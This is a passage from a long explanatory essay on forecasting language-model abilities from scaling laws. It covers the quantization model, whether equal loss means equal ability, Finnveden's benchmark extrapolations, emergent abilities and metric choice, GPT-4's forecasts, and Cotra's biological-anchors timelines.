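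Michaud and colleagues developed a mathematical model of the same kind. They assume that predicting text requires a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A language model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the k-th quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and each quantum saves the same amount of loss wherever it helps. After a model has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove comes from all the rarer ones. Adding up their shares gives

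L − L∞ ∝ n^(−α)

where L∞ is the loss floor. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the model, so the loss follows a power law in size with exponent α. If a model needs to see a minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, the loss also follows a power law in the amount of text, with exponent α/(α+1).

For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for size. With that value, doubling the number of quanta a model has learned lowers its reducible loss by only 5.6%. Under the same formula, a skill that helps with a tenth as many tokens needs ten times as much text and about 8.4 times as many parameters to learn. Michaud and colleagues suggested that people could forecast abilities this way if they knew roughly how often a skill would help with prediction. That frequency is easier to estimate for adding numbers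 than for something like designing an experiment.

They first tested the idea by training small networks on 500 artificial puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle fairly abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell along a smooth power law. Abrupt improvements can therefore add up to a smooth curve, at least when the data have the structure the theory assumes.

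The evidence from language is weaker. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpreted this to mean that many quanta contribute to the same prediction. They admitted that it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they trained only one model of each size.

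They also looked for the quanta by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouping those whose loss responded to the same changes in the model's parameters. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Plotted by rank on logarithmic axes, the group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is consistent with the theory, but it would also fit any α from about 0.04 to 0.44.

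The predicted relation between the two exponents is easier to check against other studies. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 for model size implies an exponent of 0.25 for text, which is fairly close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Epoch AI's corrected fit agrees less well, since its exponent for size implies 0.26 for text but the fitted value is 0.37.

Later papers have mostly revised the theory of how networks learn quanta. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) treats the quantization model as a special case and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) questions the assumption that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, which makes sense only for the simplest training algorithm. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to derive a law in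 which a model's size and its supply of unrepeated text together limit how many quanta it can learn.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises the most important objection for forecasting. The quantization model usually treats skills as independent, but many build on others. If a language model has to learn a skill's prerequisites first, the skill's frequency in text isn't enough to predict when the model will learn it.

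In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated changes in loss according to the directions in which a model's parameters moved during training, then grouped examples whose loss had changed in similar ways. In both arithmetic and English text, some groups showed abrupt improvements that the smooth overall loss had hidden.

Scores on a task can jump, as Branwen expected, even when the learning behind them is gradual, as nost thought. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks slowly built useful internal features before they abruptly mastered the task. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) also points out that a jump could come from one new computation or from several partial ones.

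### Equal losses, unequal abilities

A forecaster without a theory of how loss relates to ability can't just test one model at each loss, because models with the same loss can have different abilities. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that such models can differ if they have different sizes or training algorithms, or if one of them goes on training after its loss has stopped falling. The researchers measured how well a simple classifier could perform a task using a model's internal representations. At the same loss, larger models did better by 6.9% and 4.5% on two kinds of artificial data, and by 2.0% on text generated by the language model OPT, which was the data closest to ordinary writing.

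*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that loss predicts performance well regardless of a model's size or amount of training text. As one check, the researchers read losses and scores off the published charts for LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. On six tests of question answering and common sense, most of the points followed the same trend, with scores rising as loss fell. The exception was the largest model, which at losses above 1.8 scored lower than smaller models with the same loss. The researchers thought smoothing in the charts might explain this. If loss does determine scores, each ability should have a threshold loss below which it appears.

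The two findings can be reconciled because the LLaMA models share a design and cover a range of losses, so a difference of a few percent at equal loss would hardly affect the overall trend. Small differences in loss are a less reliable guide to capability. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models of the same design and size, trained on the same amount of text, that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero during training. The researchers then trained the models further on reasoning tasks. In all five groups of models, the one with the lower loss sometimes reasoned better, but in three groups it also sometimes reasoned worse.

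The choice of training text probably matters more than any of these settings. In the quantization model, adding text that uses a skill makes that skill more frequent, so smaller models learn it. Two developers with the same budget could build models with similar losses on their own training text but quite different abilities. A threshold measured on one mixture of web pages might not apply to a mixture with more mathematics and code.

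### What a multiple of compute buys

If small reductions in loss can bring large gains in ability, they might be worth a very large increase in compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the January 2020 law, under which halving the loss takes a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable when the compute it needs grows that fast. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, according to estimates Ord cites, but they don't change the exponent.

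He also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. On the GPT-3 curve, a 70-fold increase reduces the loss by 18%. In most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources and would worry if every further improvement required another such increase.

Ord's arithmetic is correct, but he measures the loss from zero rather than from the floor, which is 1.69 nats in the original Chinchilla fit. Going from 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens to 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens takes 100 times the compute. In that fit, the loss falls from 2.53 to 2.11 nats, which is only 17% of the total but half of the loss above the floor. Halving the loss that models can remove therefore takes about a hundred times the compute rather than a million.

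The quantization model assumes that a model with twice the parameters learns twice as many quanta, or skills, so returns don't diminish at all when measured in skills per parameter. Each new skill is rarer than the ones before it, but it isn't necessarily less valuable. Very little web text involves finding a flaw in a proof, for example.

Ord allows that real-world effects may scale much better than the loss. Profits could rise quickly with small technical improvements, and each model might earn enough to pay for training the next. On his account, the scaling laws impressed the leaders of the big laboratories because there was so much room to spend more. A large company could afford a model that cost thousands of times as much as any before it, and the model might be a bargain if it could do half of all human work. Ord's calculation of the price doesn't show whether the model could do that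 work, which is the question nost raised with his fourth claim.

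## Predicting test scores from loss

nost doubted that a falling loss makes models more capable fast enough to matter. GPT-3's published results offered a way to put numbers on that doubt, because Brown and colleagues had given the same tests to eight models of different sizes and had also recorded each model's loss. The main attempt to use those results came from Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He plotted the test scores against loss, extended the trends, and used the 2020 scaling laws to work out what it would cost to reach the losses he needed.

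### Eight models and eleven kinds of task

Finnveden plotted the scores against loss, although model size would have been simpler, because Brown and colleagues had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more text than the 2020 laws recommend for the small ones. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a trend fitted to size would understate how much a larger, efficiently trained model gains.

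Plotting against loss avoids the problem if a model's test scores depend only on its loss, not on whether it reached that loss by being larger or by training on more text. Finnveden assumed this. Later studies found some differences in scores between models with equal loss, but they are small compared with the range of scores on his plot.

He then proceeded in five steps:

1. He took the few-shot scores and sorted them into the eleven categories of the GPT-3 paper, which range from translation and reading comprehension to arithmetic.
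2. He rescaled every score so that guessing at random counts as 0% and the best possible performance as 100%.
3. He plotted the rescaled scores against the logarithm of the loss.
4. He fitted straight lines and S-curves to each category and to the average of all eleven.
5. He used a scaling law to convert each loss into parameters, tokens, operations and dollars.

The rescaling makes scores on different kinds of test comparable. Suppose a test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and people score 90%. Finnveden generally set the maximum about 5 points above the human score, so the maximum here is 95%. A model that scores 60% has covered 35 of the 70 points between chance and the maximum, so its rescaled score is 50%. The maximum was often a rough guess. For translation, he found no good data and set it at 55% on the usual quality measure.

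He weighted each category equally. OpenAI's plot averaged over individual tests, and its curve turned sharply upward at the largest model. Ten of those tests were arithmetic, whereas the average category had about 4.5, so the sudden improvement in arithmetic pulled up the whole average. With equal weights, most of the acceleration disappeared. But equal weights also count a set of SAT analogy questions as heavily as SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight tests.

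Most categories followed roughly straight lines with similar slopes, and GPT-3's scores were close to those extrapolated from the smaller models' scores. Finnveden found the similarity across categories surprising, though he noted that it comes partly from researchers choosing tests that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models.

Straight-line and S-curve fits give different predictions beyond the existing data. A straight line eventually passes 100%, so it must be too optimistic near the top. An S-curve levels off, but nobody can tell from noisy data on its lower half where it will start to bend. Finnveden used S-curves that bend at 50%. He thought they were the more sensible guess, but somewhat more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic because the scores so far showed no sign of bending.

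### What near-maximum scores would cost

To turn losses into compute, Finnveden could not simply extend the compute law past the crossing. He started instead from the 2020 formula that gives loss from model size and amount of text. Following OpenAI's October hypothesis, he assumed a single pass through the text, and he chose the cheapest combination for each loss L:

- N = 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2 parameters
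- D = 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71 tokens

Training takes 6 × N × D operations, and he assumed that a dollar bought 2.4 × 10¹⁷ of them. The table applies his formulas to three budgets.

| Compute, as a multiple of GPT-3's | Cost at 2020 prices | Parameters | Tokens | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 6 trillion | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | $130 billion | 130 trillion | 41 trillion | 1.00 |
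| 1 million | $1.3 trillion | 480 trillion | 110 trillion | 0.91 |

Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would require at least 1,000 times more compute, at a cost of around $1 billion. A 100-fold increase would probably not be enough, but a 10,000-fold increase might be. He thought it more likely than not that models would get there with a 100,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold increase, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better algorithms might cut that by a factor of ten, even allowing for the difficulty of finding enough text, and cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years might lower the cost further, to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

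He acknowledged that these figures could change substantially. Using another set of constants from the same 2020 paper raises the compute estimate by a factor of two to five. The largest public collection of web text held a little over a trillion tokens. He expected developers to find at least ten times as much, but ten times that amount would still fall short of the 41 trillion tokens in the table's second row.

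The losses in the last column, between 0.41 and 0.31 bits per character, are a bigger difficulty. Like Branwen's target, they are well under Shannon's lower bound, and no model can reach them if the minimum loss for text is anywhere near the values that later fits suggested. Finnveden had considered this, and expected test scores to keep rising with compute much as before even if the loss began to level off. On that view, the losses at the far end of his plot are effectively labels for amounts of compute, and the forecast depends on a steady relation between compute and scores that nobody had tested in that range.

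A language researcher who commented on the forecast also questioned what the top of the vertical axis measures. On many tests, the people who wrote the answer key disagreed about ambiguous questions, so the test can't distinguish good answers from bad ones above the human score. A model may therefore reach the maximum and still be worse than a person at the skill the test was meant to measure.

### The tasks that did not follow the line

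Three categories clearly departed from the straight lines. On arithmetic and word scrambling (putting shuffled letters back in order), scores barely improved among the smaller models and improved very fast among the largest. On ANLI, scores stayed near chance until GPT-3, where they only just began to rise.

ANLI tests whether a model can tell if a statement agrees with a short description. Its creators built it in three rounds. In each round, they trained a model on the earlier questions and paid people to write new ones that would fool it. Finnveden suspected that this explained the low scores, and he did not extend any curve for ANLI. The language researcher pointed out that the questions were still easier for GPT-3 than they could have been, because nobody had written them to fool GPT-3 in particular.

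Finnveden attributed the jumps in arithmetic and scrambling to the narrowness of the tasks. A model that begins to learn the trick can apply it to nearly every question. He inferred that scaling might bring surprises on other narrow tasks but was less likely to bring a surprise across a wide range of tasks at once.

Branwen had a more specific explanation. He had already blamed the tokenizer for GPT-3's trouble with scrambled words, and he now blamed it for the trouble with arithmetic too. He thought GPT-3 first had to memorize which digits or letters each token stands for, and that the task was straightforward after that. He predicted that if developers gave models single digits or letters, much smaller models would match GPT-3's scores and the curves would be much smoother.

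If Branwen was right, the model size at which arithmetic appeared depended as much on OpenAI's tokenizer as on arithmetic itself. That would be reassuring about those two jumps, but it would not help a forecaster much with the next one, because the forecaster would have to know in advance which tasks the input format was obstructing. Branwen said that the importance of such jumps depends on how many tasks have a hidden trick, and that children's development also looks steady from day to day even though it consists of many plateaus and breakthroughs.

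### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4 against the curves

In April 2022 Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens with about eight times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden added PaLM's scores to his old plot in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) and kept the S-curves he had fitted to the GPT-3 models.

| Category | PaLM compared with the 2020 curve |
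|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | above |
| Common sense, reading comprehension | on the curve |
| Completing passages, Winograd (pronouns), question answering | below |
| Average of the categories | on the curve |

Scores on ANLI, which Finnveden had declined to extrapolate, improved a great deal. He called the average "amusingly right-on-trend" but advised against reading much into it, since his weighting of the categories was arbitrary. He also thought PaLM should have done better than the curve, because the curve was fitted to 2020 methods and Google claimed to have improved its methods in the two years since GPT-3.

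The comparison also relies on an estimated loss for PaLM. Google did not publish a loss that could go on the plot, so Finnveden calculated one from PaLM's size and amount of training text, using the 2020 scaling laws. GPT-3 had done slightly worse than those laws predict. If PaLM did too, its true loss was higher than the plot shows, and its scores were better for that loss than they seem. The result therefore supports predicting scores from compute over an eightfold increase in compute, but it can't separate an error in the predicted loss from an error in predicting scores from loss.

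By then the Chinchilla paper had appeared, and readers tried to work out how it affected the forecast. One overlaid the two papers' curves and estimated that 10²⁵ operations would now achieve what had previously taken 10²⁷. Finnveden objected that this ignored his earlier correction for the contradiction in the 2020 laws, and that losses from the two papers were not comparable. In 2023 he redid the plot using Chinchilla's estimate of the loss above the floor. The new axis implied faster progress even before he added any new models, because it was based on developers using their compute more efficiently.

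He then added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. For PaLM-2 he had to rely on a press leak of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, and he estimated its effective compute at between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Its average score was slightly above the trend at the lower figure and slightly below it at the upper one, and it was strong and weak in much the same categories as PaLM. For GPT-4 he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI had published scores for only four of the more than twenty tests. GPT-4 did better than the curve on grade-school science questions, matched it on a test about how everyday scenes continue, and did worse on working out what pronouns refer to and on reading that requires arithmetic. Its average was again on trend, though here too he had expected a somewhat higher score because of better algorithms and the further training OpenAI had given the model.

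Three models from two companies had now scored close to a trend drawn through a single family of models from 2020, which is a good record for a method that Finnveden had described as shaky. But the record covers a small range of compute. GPT-4's estimated compute is about 64 times GPT-3's, which is less than two of the five or six orders of magnitude that he thought near-maximum scores would require. One reader took the 2023 plots to mean that models were within a factor of 100 in compute of reaching 95%, but Finnveden preferred the plot with more tests, which suggested that reaching 90% would take about one more order of magnitude and reaching 95% about three.

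Another reader objected that S-curves extrapolate badly and recommended a formula that joins several power laws. Finnveden took this to mean that a forecaster can't learn much about how fast scores approach the maximum from how fast they rise above chance. He found this plausible. The two halves of his S-curves have the same shape only because he chose a symmetric formula.

### Whether the jumps are in the models or in the marking

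Finnveden had treated sudden improvements as exceptions, but Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) focused on them in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not. They argued that nobody can therefore predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the smaller models' performance, and that further scaling might bring more of them. A plot like Finnveden's shows no trend to extrapolate for these abilities, because every point before the jump is at chance level.

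According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the organizers of BIG-bench had already proposed two indicators for each task to measure how common this was. Linearity is high when scores rise steadily with model size, and breakthroughness is high when scores rise only after models pass a certain size.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers mark the answers, and that the same models improve smoothly under a different marking scheme. janus had made a similar point to nost about tasks with a hundred steps.

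Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers marked correct | Loss on these tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
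| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 2 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 0.05 |

The model with 50% per-token accuracy gets half of each answer right on average, but on a test of 200 questions it would most likely score zero, the same as a model with no ability at the task. Between 80% and 95%, per-token accuracy rises by less than a fifth while the test score rises more than fivefold. If the researcher instead counts the average number of wrong tokens per answer, the same progress looks unremarkable, with the count falling from five to two to one to a half.

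For some tests, this lets forecasters predict a jump in scores before any model has made it. If per-token accuracy follows a steady trend in the smaller models, they can extend that trend and raise the result to the tenth power. In that case, the objection that emergent abilities are unpredictable by definition applies only to forecasts based on the final score alone.

Jumps in an all-or-nothing score can still matter even if a smoother metric improves steadily. Someone who asks a model for a ten-digit account number can't use one with even one wrong digit, so the all-or-nothing score may better measure how useful the model is. The smoother metric explains why the model suddenly became useful, but it doesn't show that its usefulness grew gradually.

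Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump, either. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, accept that another metric can sometimes smooth out a breakthrough, but point to other breakthroughs that later researchers found "stubbornly emergent". On some tests, larger models also do worse than smaller ones, at least over some range of sizes, and partial credit can't explain that decline.

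### Forecasts that OpenAI made for GPT-4

A forecast made in advance is stronger evidence than a smooth curve drawn afterwards. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts, one of which was of loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which none of the models had trained on.

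The other forecast concerned programming ability. HumanEval is a set of problems in which a model has to write a Python function, and the pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and found that, over a selected group of problems, the average of −log(pass rate) falls approximately as a power law in compute. Taking the logarithm makes the pass rate behave like a loss, which shows progress even while a model nearly always fails. If a model improves from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred, its −log(pass rate) falls from 6.9 to 4.6.

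OpenAI left out the fifteen hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published the curve for one of the easier groups, and its predictions for most of the others were nearly as good. This showed only that OpenAI could forecast performance on problems that small models occasionally solve. The method cannot make predictions for problems they never solve, because the pass rate is zero and zero has no finite logarithm.

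The report also gave an example of a capability that OpenAI said remained hard to predict. In the "hindsight neglect" task, the model reads about a bet and how it turned out, then has to say whether taking the bet was a good decision. Larger models had been getting worse at this, apparently because they judged the decision by the outcome. Extrapolating from their scores would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

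Outsiders could make only cruder forecasts, but one was fairly accurate. Before GPT-4's release, a forecaster had fitted a straight line between models' losses and their scores on the MMLU exam questions. The follow-up, *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions*, uses that line to infer GPT-4's loss from its score. The score of 86.4% implies a loss of about 1.85 per word, close to the forecaster's advance estimate of 1.87. Because the 1.85 is inferred from the fitted line rather than measured, the agreement supports the forecast as a whole but can't confirm the loss estimate or the line separately.

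### Averages of tests and single tests

Individual successful forecasts do not show how often such forecasts fail. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) addresses this with a back-test, which uses only earlier data to forecast results that are already known. It covers 11 model designs in 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The method resembles Finnveden's. A scaling law converts each model's size and amount of training text into a loss, and an S-curve relates the loss to scores on MMLU and on BIG-bench. The researchers hid the results of the best-trained models, fitted the curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the hidden scores.

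Predictions of scores averaged over a whole benchmark were off by 6 percentage points on average across a tenfold increase in compute, and by more across larger increases. The method also needed data from models that had already made some progress, because curves fitted only to weak models predicted steep rises poorly. If the trends held, Epoch AI expected models to pass the human level of 80% on BIG-bench at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times its estimate for GPT-4, and saw a 90% chance of this happening by 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

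Scores on single tasks were harder to predict. The errors were under 10% for more than half of the tasks, which is much better than guessing, but for a minority the predictions were far off. An average over many tasks hides these errors, just as average loss hides individual skills. A forecaster can know that the average will rise by 15 points without knowing which tasks will account for the rise.

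Tasks marked as multiple choice were among the hardest to predict, even though a multiple-choice answer is a single token and the tenth-power effect can't arise. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the incorrect answer options. A made-up question with four options illustrates this.

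| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 5% | 12% |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | 4%, 3%, 2% | 14%, 3%, 2% |
| Loss on the correct option (nats) | 3.00 | 2.12 |
| Correct option's share among the four | 36% | 39% |
| Marked | correct | wrong |

The rest of the probability goes to tokens that are not among the options. The larger model has learned what kind of word the answer is, which raised the probability of the correct option but raised that of one wrong option even more. Its loss is therefore lower, but it does worse on the test. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change with scale, and smooth laws for loss contain no information about that. As *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*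 (2026) summarizes the finding, picking the most likely option and marking it right or wrong degrades the relation between loss and score.

Exact matching over many tokens hides steady progress, which a forecaster can recover by counting tokens. Multiple choice creates a different problem because it introduces new quantities that a forecaster would have to predict separately. Schaeffer and colleagues hoped that people designing tests for the most advanced models would consider predictability from the start.

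Lourie, Hu and Cho were more pessimistic about existing tests. They classified the results for all 46 tasks in an earlier study that had reported reliable laws for test scores. On 18 tasks, or 39%, scores improved smoothly, following a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to show one.

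The 39% figure isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's finding that more than half of tasks are predictable to within 10%, because the two studies used different criteria. Lourie and colleagues tested whether a straight line fits, so a clean S-curve counts as a failure. Epoch AI fitted S-curves and measured only the size of the error, so a task with no trend can count as a success if its scores hardly move. Neither study's figure is the probability that a forecast for a new test will work.

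To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure the loss of all of them on some common text. Lourie and colleagues' more damaging result is that the choice of common text can reverse the conclusion. On HellaSwag, a test about everyday scenes, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve when loss was measured on ordinary web pages. When it was measured on computer programs, one collection seemed much better than the other. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching between the two measures of loss reversed which collection looked better.

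Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two groups had both used, and found that the groups' results followed visibly different trends on three of them. On one, a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other. The two studies differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the second group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. That problem is easy to fix with more models. Lourie and colleagues acknowledged that better methods might overcome many of the other failures too, and described their result as one about current practice.

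### Known tests and unknown abilities

Later research has narrowed down when loss predicts scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a consistent pattern in models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and others on paraphrases of it. On each task, all the models fell on a single curve relating scores to loss.

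That is a stronger claim than Finnveden needed in 2020, and not everyone accepts it without exceptions, since the studies of model size and weight decay found differences at equal loss. It also explains some of the inconsistency that Lourie, Hu and Cho found, because their reversals came from comparing different training datasets. The condition is hard for a forecaster to meet, because developers will change the training text for next year's model if a better mixture is available.

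Even with the data fixed, the forecast can be no more accurate than the loss estimate it uses. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they found no usable law. They needed 256 to get an accurate one, and small errors still added up when they extended it to larger models. They recommend small experiments mainly for understanding how a design behaves, and advise caution with numerical extrapolation.

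Other researchers predict test scores from more detailed information than a single average loss. The usual S-curve method assumes that average loss is enough to predict every score and that all scores follow a curve of the same shape. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) drops both assumptions and trains a neural network to forecast scores. The network takes the language model's past test scores and its probabilities for individual tokens, and returns a range of likely future scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* looks for quantities that track future scores better than loss or compute does. One test uses the first 80,000 steps of a training run to predict scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute.

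Test scores can also be predicted without using loss. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues collected published scores for many families of models and found that a few underlying factors account for most of the differences between them. Families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those factors. Measured against these factors, several abilities that had looked emergent followed smooth S-curves that could be predicted from small models, and results on simple tests predicted how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require acting over several steps. These observational scaling laws allow outsiders to make forecasts without training any models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cautions that developers increasingly train models on material resembling the tests, which can make scores look more predictable than the abilities behind them.

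The same paper describes a split, now found throughout this research, between controlled experiments, where scores often follow simple laws in compute, and the models companies release, where scores vary widely even at similar compute. Released models vary because developers keep training them after they have learned to predict text, for instance to follow instructions or to suit people's preferences. This later training can raise a score a lot without changing the compute included in a scaling law. A law that covers only text prediction therefore gives at best a rough center for a wide range of scores.

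By 2026, a developer can often use smaller models to predict how a model trained with at least ten times as much compute will score on an existing test, if the training text stays fixed, the smaller models already score above chance, and the metric reflects partial progress. The forecast is much less reliable if any of these conditions isn't met. All of the methods, including the observational ones, require an existing test and past scores on it.

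The correspondence between loss and capability isn't enough to forecast which new abilities will appear. *Small-Scale Experiments* applies it even to capabilities that are hard to know in advance. Two models with equal losses should share these capabilities, but we can't tell from the losses what they are. Even if we could predict next year's loss perfectly, we would know only that the new model will match any other model with the same data and loss, which doesn't help if no such model exists yet.

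An ability that can at first be forecast only by analogy can later be forecast from test results, as happened with programming. None of the tests on Finnveden's 2020 plot involved writing code, so he had no curve for it. Because he had seen GPT-3 write some code, he assumed that programming was about as hard as the other language tasks and would improve along with them. A few years later, OpenAI could predict GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems before the model was finished, using the results of smaller models that could solve some of them.

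## Two attempts to get from prediction to long tasks

Forecasts of test scores covered only existing tests, most of which required short answers. Transformative AI would have to carry out long tasks such as research projects, for which nobody had a past trend to extrapolate. Two methods tried to forecast performance on long tasks without first predicting test scores. Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how large a network would have to be, then asked how much training it would need to learn long tasks. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu asked how low a model's loss would have to fall before a judge could no longer tell its long texts from a person's.

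### A brain-sized network and the length of its tasks

Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, shared a draft of her report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* in 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI. Her central estimate has three steps:

1. She took the brain's computation to be about 10¹⁵ operations per second and raised this tenfold, because artificial networks will plausibly be less efficient. Dividing by the operations that existing networks spend per parameter on about a second of data gave a median of roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Her 80% interval ran from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸.
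2. She used scaling laws to estimate how many training samples a network of that size needs.
3. She multiplied the cost by the effective horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse at the task.

A model that predicts the next token gets feedback on every token, which a person would read in about a quarter of a second. A model learning to plan experiments might have to work for days before anyone could tell whether its strategy was good. If it needs as many rounds of feedback as a language model needs tokens, the compute needed to train it grows in proportion to the time each round takes.

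Finnveden's formulas from the previous section can illustrate the calculation, although Cotra used her own constants. With these formulas, a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters is trained on about 7.6 × 10¹³ tokens. Training takes 1.4 × 10²⁹ operations, about 440,000 times as many as for GPT-3, and costs around $570 billion at 2020 prices. With a horizon 100,000 times longer, training the same network takes 1.4 × 10³⁴ operations and costs $57 quadrillion, several hundred times the world's annual economic output.

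Finnveden gives the factor of 100,000 as an example for a task where each evaluation takes several days of data. The figure is loose, since 100,000 quarter-seconds are only about seven hours.

Under Cotra's assumptions, a developer with a fixed budget would have to wait about 23 years to make up a factor of 100,000 in compute. She expected hardware to become ten times cheaper every eight or nine years, and for short horizons she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every three years.

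Cotra spread her probability over six anchors, which covered different horizons and different ways of using the brain. She reserved some in case all six were too low.

| Anchor | What training requires | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the computation a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network, with seconds to minutes per verdict | 20% |
| Medium horizon | the same network, with hours to days per verdict | 30% |
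| Long horizon | the same network, with weeks to years per verdict | 15% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with years per verdict | 10% |
| Evolution | the computation of all nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | more than any of the anchors suggests | 10% |

Combined with Cotra's assumptions about hardware, algorithms and spending, these weights gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. When she shared the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had worked mostly on the structure of the framework. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a later defense on Cold Takes, concedes most of the specific criticisms but values the method for the limits it puts on plausible dates.

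### GPT-3's scores inside the model

Finnveden used his benchmark curves within Cotra's framework, which assumes that a network needs about as many parameters to match people on short tasks as on long ones, and that only the amount of training differs. Under this assumption, evidence about short tasks also helps estimate how large a network must be for long tasks.

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden treated GPT-3's tests as tasks with a horizon of about one token. His curves approached their maximum near Cotra's median parameter count. He concluded that his extrapolation was some evidence for her estimate.

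The agreement is weaker than it looks, because near-maximum scores on these tests don't amount to human ability on every short task. The tests are all in language and cover only a small part of what people can do in a few seconds. Someone could try to correct for this by estimating the fraction of the brain that handles language and scaling up the network accordingly, but Finnveden doubted that this was fair. A system that works only with text could still be transformative, and nobody knows whether planning or scientific insight takes up more of the brain than language does.

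Other considerations suggest the network could be smaller. Researchers keep replacing easy test questions with ones that current models get wrong, so the remaining tests may be harder than ordinary short tasks. Within a few years, researchers focused on short tasks might also find a much better method than scaling up GPT-3 and putting examples in its prompt. On balance, Finnveden thought his method was slightly more likely to overestimate the number of parameters than to underestimate it.

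### Whether a task has one horizon

Finnveden used the framework but doubted that horizon length was a coherent quantity. People take in far more visual data than words each second, so recognizing an image has a longer horizon than predicting a token when horizons are measured in data, even though it takes a person only a moment. Cotra measured horizons by the time a person would need, and Finnveden did not know how to reconcile the two measures.

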